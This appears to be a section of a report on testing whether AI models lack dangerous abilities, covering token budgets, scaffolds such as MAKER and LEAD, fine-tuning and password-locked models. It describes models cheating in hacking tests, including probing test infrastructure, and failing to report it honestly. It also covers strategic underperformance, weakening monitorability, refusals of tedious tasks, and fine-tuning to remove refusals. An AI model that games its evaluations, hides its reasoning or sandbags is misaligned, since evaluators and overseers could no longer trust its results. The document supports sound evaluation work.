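Larger token budgets don't always raise scores much. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity. On HealthBench, which marks answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. All six models' scores had levelled off within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied greatly between models and the researchers used only 12 problems.

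Feedback may explain much of the difference. A model writing code or attacking a network can see whether an attempt worked and correct its mistakes, while a model answering a medical question has only its own judgment. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by letting models submit answers repeatedly and, in half the attempts, telling them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it.

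This fits the earlier defence of the linking premise, that models may struggle with tasks whose answers nobody can check quickly. A developer could reasonably expect extra tokens to help less on such a task, but would still have to measure the gain.

Even a flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because the model may do better if the evaluator spends the same tokens differently. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the HealthBench budget among ten separate attempts, the share of questions on which at least one answer reached the median score rose from 50% to 78%. To benefit fully, a user would have to recognise the best of the ten answers. On FrontierMath, dividing the budget made three of the newer models do worse, probably because each attempt became too short.

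Older models tend to gain less from long attempts. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests this is due to how developers trained them. If a model's training attempts were never longer than 100,000 tokens, it might improve up to that length and then stop. Some newer models keep improving far beyond the lengths used in training. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and thinks developers began to master it only within the past year. Outsiders rarely know how long the training attempts were, so they can't predict where a model will level off. A developer might be able to show a real plateau for an older model, but shouldn't assume that its successor will have one in the same place.

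The evidence for this is strongest in cybersecurity and software. AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show that larger compute budgets help, but too small to estimate success rates precisely. It also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue on every kind of software task.

### Models that cheat

An evaluator can also overestimate a model, particularly if it cheats. AISI defines cheating as an action outside the scope or rules of a task that the model takes to reach the goal by a shortcut. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the computer that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried this in some of its hacking exercises, without anyone prompting it to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*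 gives the rates:

| Model | Attempts in which AISI detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. They are probably too low, because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases. They don't mean that 8% to 14% of AISI's published successes are false. AISI staff read the transcripts of its published capability tests, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results.

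The evaluator can't rely on the model to report what it did. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. A larger budget presumably gives a model more time to find a shortcut, so successes late in a long attempt need careful checking.

Cheating can make a measurement almost useless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gave about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

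Counting every shortcut as a failure favours the developer in an inability case, though it may seem cautious. A model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly, so it is better to close the loophole and run the test again.

Some cheating is direct evidence of the ability being tested. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt failed and triggered a security alert, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems. Although the model scored nothing on the exercise, a developer arguing that it couldn't help with hacking would have to explain the incident.

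### Choosing a budget and deciding when to stop

The budget for an inability test should cover what a plausible attacker could spend, which may be far more than evaluators usually allow. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two. AISI found V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5 on 70 hacking exercises, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At these prices, a developer can hardly defend that limit by saying that attackers couldn't afford more.

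AISI plans to find a "minimum informative budget" by adding tokens until the model stops solving harder tasks. This may be expensive, since AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) says that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. If the evaluator runs out of money while the score is still rising, the safety case should present the score as a lower bound and leave a margin for what an attacker might achieve with more money or lower token prices.

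The evaluator then has to divide the tokens among attempts. For software and mathematics, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts beat one long attempt only when the total budget was close to the largest they tested. On HealthBench, ten attempts were better once the total reached about 23,000 tokens. For a long attack, it therefore makes sense to give each attempt enough tokens to finish before adding more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solvable by a model only if at least two attempts solved it, to exclude lucky successes. An attacker can benefit from luck, so an inability case should report single successes too.

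An evaluator who stops repeating a test too early may miss a rare success. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes AISI's tool for ending the repeats once the range of plausible success rates is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. A model that keeps failing reaches that point quickly, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool requires a range one-fifth as wide, or 1 point in this example. In nine trials, the tool saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and barely changed the scores. None of those trials had a success rate low enough to trigger the stricter requirement, which Pilditch tested separately. The evaluator still has to decide what success rate would be acceptable for the harm in question.

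Irregular suggests also reporting the average cost per success. This cost is high with a very small budget because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest, to measure ability without overspending.

Choosing the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success could make it too small for a safety case. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt uses its whole budget, each success takes an average of 40 million tokens with the smaller budget and about 167 million with the larger one. But an evaluator who chose the smaller budget would miss every task that takes more than 2 million tokens to solve. That budget may be the right choice for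 estimating the cost of attacking many easy targets. An attacker who wants to break into one difficult target would pay for the larger budget, so the evaluator should calculate tokens per success separately for the hardest tasks.

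## Retesting with tools and scaffolding

Some failures remain even when a model has tokens to spare. The best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time. A larger disk can never go on a smaller one, so the solver moves the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others back on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

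In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading models stopped solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at around eight disks, which takes at least 255 moves. A developer might argue that a model that can't follow a simple procedure for that long can't carry out a long cyberattack. Other researchers retested the result using programs, shorter steps and voting, and by November models in a scaffold had solved the puzzle with 20 disks.

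### What Apple found

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on puzzles because they could increase the difficulty one piece at a time and check every move with a simulator. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each with up to 64,000 tokens, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had no tools and had to write out every move, and an attempt failed if it contained a single wrong move.

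Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and each soon reached a size it never solved. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included an algorithm.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks. They mentioned pattern matching only as an open question, but The Decoder reported that they argued models act as pattern matchers.

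Their most useful data for a sceptic show where the first wrong move occurs. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50. If a model solves five disks 95% of the time, it makes roughly one error in 600 moves. At that rate, it would solve eight disks about 66% of the time and would usually get well past move 50. The error rate per move therefore seems to have risen with puzzle size, which occasional slips at a constant rate can't explain.

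*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the effect of answer length from that of puzzle size. The researchers kept the number of disks at ten and asked for more and more of the opening moves. They also labelled the disks in random order so that a model couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed, but it followed the curve they expected if small random errors accumulate. Other explanations might fit the same curve, but the result makes it harder to treat a sudden collapse as a sign that reasoning has failed.

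### Refusals, impossible puzzles and a satirical rebuttal

Some of the failures occurred because the models didn't try to work through the puzzle. Chan (2025) reran the Hanoi test in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote an incorrect list of moves without working it out. Claude Opus 4 called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone" and refused to attempt it. This explains why models wrote less reasoning for larger puzzles and may explain some of the early mistakes, but it doesn't explain the failures at seven and eight disks.

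The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen also pointed out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, there is no solution, so every model failed.

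Lawsen later said that the comment was meant as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*), and The Decoder reports that he described it as full of errors. The comment's first version assumed that models had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which would have used up the token limit at about seven disks. After correcting this, Lawsen calculated that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks and accepted that the models had failed well before that. The test of the programs also had too few trials for reliable statistics.

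In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus took the errors as a reason to think Apple's conclusion still stood. But two of the comment's claims don't depend on Lawsen's intentions. Chan also noted that the River Crossing puzzles were impossible and that frontier models can write the Hanoi program.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response to critics. They removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and noted that the failures at seven and eight disks were well within the token limit. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the most likely token, and it still failed at eight disks. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a model run this way can still make mistakes that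 accumulate.

They also supplied an algorithm for a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, to check whether the lack of improvement was specific to Hanoi, and again saw no improvement. This algorithm was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. Carrying it out by hand could take far longer than writing out the solution, so the result is weak evidence that models can't follow instructions.

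They defended the ban on tools by comparing the test to a mathematics exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method, and software would hide that. Programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, and a model that recalls one hasn't shown that it can reason through the steps.

This is a good defence of an experiment about reasoning. But a safety case concerns what an attacker can do with the model, and a program that the model recalls from training prints the same 32,767 moves as one it invents. Tools also help beyond this puzzle. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two frontier models without tools collapsed on problems that required many reasoning steps. When they could write, run and revise code, their success rate per step stayed much more stable as the problems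 got longer.

### Shorter steps that didn't help

If the length of the answer is the problem, asking for fewer moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the model had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

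The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. This did worse, and the pair began to struggle at four disks. Most of their moves were legal, but they went back and forth without reaching the goal. The researchers concluded that output limits only partly explained the failures on Hanoi.

The River Crossing results were very different when the test included only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter puzzle with very few solutions. It had little difficulty with the smallest puzzles, including the three-pair version that most of Apple's models had failed. Gemini is a different model, so this doesn't refute Apple's result, but a developer could not have used that result to predict how the next model would perform.

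Neither scaffold could reliably catch a wrong move before building on it. An evaluator who had tried only these two might have concluded, without enough evidence, that scaffolding doesn't help with Hanoi.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built MAKER, a scaffold that corrects errors at every move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write long chains of thought.

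For each move, MAKER sends the model a separate request containing the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The request gives enough information to follow the usual strategy for an even number of disks, in which the solver alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

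MAKER then sends the same request several times, counts the answers as votes, and accepts a move once it is *k* votes ahead of every alternative. It also discards any answer in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

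If the model gives the right move with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case for voting), the probability of completing *s* moves without an error is

[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With *k* = 1, MAKER accepts the first answer, and the formula reduces to *p*ˢ. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, it gives:

| Lead needed to accept a move | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Success with 10 disks (1,023 moves) | Success with 20 disks (1,048,575 moves) |
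|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | 36% | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 99.9% | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Without voting, the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. Requiring a lead of three votes makes success almost certain, although the model's individual answers are no more accurate. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task with many more moves needs only a slightly larger lead.

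Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with *k* = 3, and MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The formula assumes the model is right more often than not on every move, and that a mistake in one answer doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next. The researchers checked the second assumption by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. The assumption didn't hold perfectly, since one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

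They also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. o3-mini, which had collapsed in Apple's test, had the lowest error rate of the proprietary models they compared. The rising error rate in Apple's data therefore probably came from writing a long solution in one go, not from the size of the puzzle itself. This fits Utsho and colleagues' explanation that the models collapsed because they lost track of the puzzle's state. MAKER supplies the current position with every request, so the model has much less to keep track of.

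### Moves that voting can't fix

Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If the right move has a 40% chance and one wrong move has the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of accepting the right move to 23%. Requiring a larger lead would reduce it further.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found moves like this in Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with *n* red checkers on the left of a row, *n* blue ones on the right and a gap between them, and the solver has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 for 13 checkers of each colour. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy, requested one move at a time and used the same kind of voting as MAKER. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with 11 checkers of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

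The model made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate was no more than 8% on any move, so voting worked. The mistakes on the hard moves look trivial. In the examples Pushkin and Abbé give, o4-mini mostly lost a checker when copying a long row of identical red ones. They suggest numbering the checkers might help but didn't test this.

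Their own scaffold, LEAD, first prompts the model several times for only the next move and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they differ, it prompts for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, then takes a vote among the rest on the next move. Looking ahead can sometimes reveal that a move leads to a contradiction, and starting one position earlier sometimes lets the model get right a move that it gets wrong from the current position.

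LEAD raised o4-mini's success rates to 100%, 56% and 76% for 11, 12 and 13 checkers of each colour. With 13 checkers, it used nearly five times as many tokens as voting alone. An evaluator who relied on MAKER's method would have recorded 0% at that size, and no number of extra votes would have improved the score.

LEAD has limits too. On the longest puzzles, some models agreed on a wrong move so often that the researchers had to increase the number of initial votes to 70. But the hard moves differed between models, so a scaffold that combines several models might do better than any scaffold that uses only one.

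### Who did the reasoning?

A sceptic can object that MAKER's designers did the hard part. They divided the task into single moves and put the strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to apply a rule. Meyerson and colleagues largely accept this. They distinguish insight (working out how to solve a task) from execution (carrying out the solution), and say their experiment tests execution.

The strategy in the prompts is the one that models most often suggest when nobody supplies one, which somewhat weakens the objection. The designers mainly contributed the system of single moves and voting, which other people can now reuse. But the objection still holds in that MAKER doesn't show that a model can work out an unfamiliar plan.

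What an attacker could do with the model matters more for a safety case. Clymer and colleagues' premises concern harmful strategies that users could carry out, and users can add whatever software they like. Chan makes a similar point about general intelligence, asking why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter and internet access.

The sceptics' position is least useful to a developer when the model has tools. Marcus argued that Apple's result casts doubt on whether language models *on their own* could reach general intelligence, and he recommends neurosymbolic systems instead. A model with a code interpreter is arguably such a system, so someone who agrees with Marcus about the model alone has no reason to expect the combination to fail.

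Not everything a scaffold achieves should count as the model's contribution, though. Anyone who knows the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle can write a short program that solves it with 20 disks, without a language model. If a scaffold for a harmful task contains a complete expert plan, the attacker may already have most of what they need. Evaluators should therefore compare what the attacker can do with the scaffold and the model to what they could do without the model.

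The evaluator should put the plan in the scaffold when the attacker is a non-expert using a published method, because that plan is already available. If the threat is a weapon unlike any known one, there is no plan to supply, so the evaluator should test whether the system can produce a plan itself. Voting might not help much in that test, because if a model keeps converging on one design, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did, and that design is wrong, repeated votes will keep selecting it.

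### Which scaffolds to try

An evaluator should start with a code interpreter and the general-purpose agent software that developers already distribute, since any attacker would have these tools. They still make a difference to recent models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event causes the next. In one set of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1's performance dropped sharply at around five steps when it worked alone, but declined more gradually when it used Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra held up best over long sequences when it used OpenAI's Codex CLI.

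If the model still fails, the evaluator can store the task's state outside the model and supply it again at each step. The evaluator can then try requesting one step at a time, voting, and looking several steps ahead. Steps of different lengths are worth trying, because shorter ones aren't always better. In Pushkin and Abbé's tests, GPT-5.2 did better on the longer Checkers puzzles when it could make several moves per request. For the hardest steps, the evaluator can bring in a second model.

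The scaffold should include any check on a step that an attacker could make, and let the model retry steps that fail. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It has a 3% chance of completing them all without a retry. If it can see when a step has failed and try each step up to three times, the chance rises to 97%, provided that the attempts are independent and that failures don't alert anyone or prevent another attempt. Many real tasks tolerate some mistakes, unlike the Hanoi puzzle.

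How much further retesting should go depends on the attacker. A non-expert will probably use published scaffolds or ask a model to write one. A state could employ people to build a scaffold for one task, so a model's failure with general-purpose software is weak evidence of what a state could do.

### Telling a weak scaffold from a weak model

Before blaming the model, the evaluator should confirm that the task is possible under the test conditions. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific discovery, does this by running a scripted solver on the same tasks. On the longest of its standard tasks, the solver succeeded in 13 of 14 cases and a strong model in 8, so impossible tasks can't explain most of the model's failures. A check like this would have caught Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles before any model attempted them.

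The evaluator should then read the failed attempts. A model that declines to write out a long answer, as Claude did on Hanoi, needs a different prompt or a way to run code. If two copies of a model keep repeating the same steps, the evaluator should also run one copy alone, because the scaffold may be making the model worse. The evaluator can also run a stronger model in the same scaffold. If the stronger model fails in the same way, the scaffold is more likely to be the cause.

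The most informative test is to start the model at each step, with all earlier steps already done correctly, and repeat this many times. Pushkin and Abbé did this 50 times per move for Checkers Jumping. If the errors are rare and spread evenly, the model can do every part of the task and fails the whole because errors accumulate. The evaluator can use MAKER's formula to estimate how many votes would fix that. If the errors are concentrated in a few steps, the evaluator should look at what goes wrong there and try changing how the scaffold presents those steps.

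For a cyberattack, this would mean setting up the target network as it would look after each successful stage and measuring how often the model completes the next one. A developer has good evidence that the model can't carry out the attack if it almost never gets past some stage, the attack can't avoid that stage, and neither better tools nor presenting the task differently helps. The developer also has to show that the attacker couldn't do that stage by hand or with another model. Even then, the evidence applies only to that stage of that attack, and an attacker could still succeed with a different attack that avoids it.

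## Retesting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the hardest test of a claim about what a model lacks because it changes the model's weights, which extra tokens and better scaffolds don't. Suppose a developer says that a model fails a task because it merely pattern-matches, and the model then passes after training on a few thousand examples. The claim was false if the training brought out an ability the model already had. Even if the claim was true and the training created the ability, an attacker with the same examples could make the claim false. Clymer and colleagues therefore count a failure as evidence of inability only if it persists after fine-tuning.

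Fine-tuning also tests explanations that attribute a model's failures to its design. Supervised fine-tuning usually keeps the same architecture and the same objective of predicting the next token. If a model starts to succeed after a little more of the same kind of training, its design can't have caused its earlier failures.

If nobody else can train the model, a developer can reasonably object that the fine-tuned version is a different system from the one in the safety case. That objection is not reasonable if anyone can download the model.

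### A few thousand examples

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download, on 17,000 solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The solutions came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which tries an approach, checks it and goes back if it fails. On the 2024 AIME competition, the fine-tuned model's score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% (from 5 of 30 problems to 17). OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6%. The improvement on a coding test was smaller, from 48.9% to 57.0%.

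The researchers then used only 4,618 solutions, from another reasoning model, and damaged them in various ways to find out what the model was learning. These are its average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct solutions with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
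| Correct solutions with all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct solutions with all reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |

The model can hardly have learned its arithmetic from examples in which most of the digits were random. It presumably knew the mathematics already and learned how to organise a long solution. It may only have learned to imitate the pattern of someone else's reasoning, as a sceptic could argue, but fine-tuning on the correct solutions still raised its AIME score from 5 problems to 12. An evaluator who had tested only the original model would have badly underestimated what somebody could do with it.

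These results come from mathematics and coding, where a stronger model could supply thousands of good solutions and a computer could check them. They don't show that a few thousand examples would improve a model's judgment about laboratory experiments as much.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, examined what such training changes inside a model. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model (one that has had only its initial training on text), with a version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They ran both models on the same written solutions and recorded the internal activity shortly before each instance of backtracking. They then subtracted the average activity, which left a pattern associated with backtracking.

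When Ward and colleagues added a pattern of activity from the base model to the reasoning model's activity, the reasoning model wrote words such as "wait", which signal backtracking, much more often. Adding it to the base model did not have this effect. The base model therefore already represented something relevant to backtracking, and the reasoning model learned to use it during training. A researcher who inspected only the base model could correctly report that it didn't backtrack but misjudge how much training it would need to start. Ward and colleagues studied a single reasoning model and call their result an existence proof. They also found that the pattern and backtracking each sometimes occurred without the other, so most of the mechanism remains unknown.

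*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a study of four pairs of models, suggests that the changes go beyond backtracking. Models trained to reason switched between internal modes in a more structured way, and imposing this structure on base models improved their performance on hard problems.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

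The models in these studies mostly learned from a stronger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts, so an attacker might use it where no good solutions exist. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning only improves reliability. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeded. Models did better after reinforcement learning when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its reinforcement-trained version by about 9 percentage points at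 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely solved, they found valid reasoning for 24. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did increase the number of problems a model could solve.

Some later work supports them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. An evaluator who checked only its most likely answer to each problem would have scored it zero.

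Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the gain from reinforcement learning to a small share of tokens. Training had raised a small model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Much of what looked like a missing ability was therefore a failure of elicitation. However, the later substitutions mattered more than the opening, and inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not produce the same benefit. A defender of reinforcement learning could say that knowing what to write at those few points is the new ability.

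Others argue that reinforcement learning can do more when researchers set it up differently. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that if a model never solves a problem during training, the standard method has no success to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from problems just beyond its ability. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that with frequent and correct rewards, a model can learn behaviour that the base model had almost no chance of producing. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training in stages enabled a model to solve every problem in a family designed to require a new strategy.

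The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying it directly to a partly trained base model raised the model's score both with one attempt and with 32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that researchers usually can't tell whether a new behaviour was absent before training or just rare, so part of the disagreement may be impossible to settle with ordinary models.

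*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. It proposes measuring whether the model ever produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts, and whether it can do each step when given that step alone. If the model does both, reinforcement learning should make it more reliable. If it can do the steps but never completes the whole, it needs to learn how to combine them. If it can't do the steps, it probably needs other training first.

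Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Reinforcement learning didn't improve some models that had mastered every step, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. It produced large gains after they were given a modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps.

This is a problem for a developer who uses the pattern-matching claim in Marcus's sense, that the model has familiar fragments but no general procedure for combining them. On Qu's account, such a model may need only a few worked examples before reinforcement learning becomes effective. The developer would have a stronger case if the model also failed the individual steps, and kept failing them after training on each one.

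If Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning doesn't add abilities, an evaluator can estimate what it would achieve by running the original model many times. The estimate can still be too low, because a model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all of 1,000 attempts. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions could also improve the model beyond what reinforcement learning would achieve. If reinforcement learning does add abilities, the original model's failure on every attempt is little evidence of what it could do after training. Either way, a developer who claims that a model lacks an ability has to fine-tune it to find out whether the claim still holds afterward.

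### Hiding an ability to see whether fine-tuning finds it

When a fine-tuned model still fails a task, evaluators don't know whether it lacks the ability or the fine-tuning failed to bring it out. To study this problem, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*). They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models without the password. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the ability they had failed to recover.

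Fine-tuning usually recovered most of the hidden performance. One good demonstration was often enough on tasks with long answers, such as programming, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations came from a weak model. The locked model's performance then stayed below its real level, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the hidden coding ability, but did much worse on mathematics because the locked model rarely found a correct solution to reinforce.

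The experiment is now useful mainly for its method. Its models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them to do the hidden tasks well, which may have made the abilities unusually easy to recover. In a simpler experiment, unlocking models that had been locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data.

### When a model may be underperforming on purpose

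A low score can also mislead when the model could have done better. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but that it had not yet found evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

Evaluators may find it harder to catch a model doing this by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening, judging by tests of models before their release. A model that could tell a test from real work could also do badly only in the test, so a developer who assumes it can't tell the difference needs evidence.

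Fine-tuning reduces this worry because it trains the model to perform well, and the password experiment gives some reason to expect that to work. But the locked models weren't trying to resist training, so the experiment can't show that fine-tuning would work on a model that was.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that anyone can download and modify. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable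 model from scratch.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing harmful requests. For biology, they trained it further with a web browser and specialist data, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal and a browser.

They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and below it on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the two models scored about the same on average.

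In cybersecurity, training made little difference, and the model stayed below o3. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and a scaffold that chose the best of several possible next actions, but neither added more than four percentage points.

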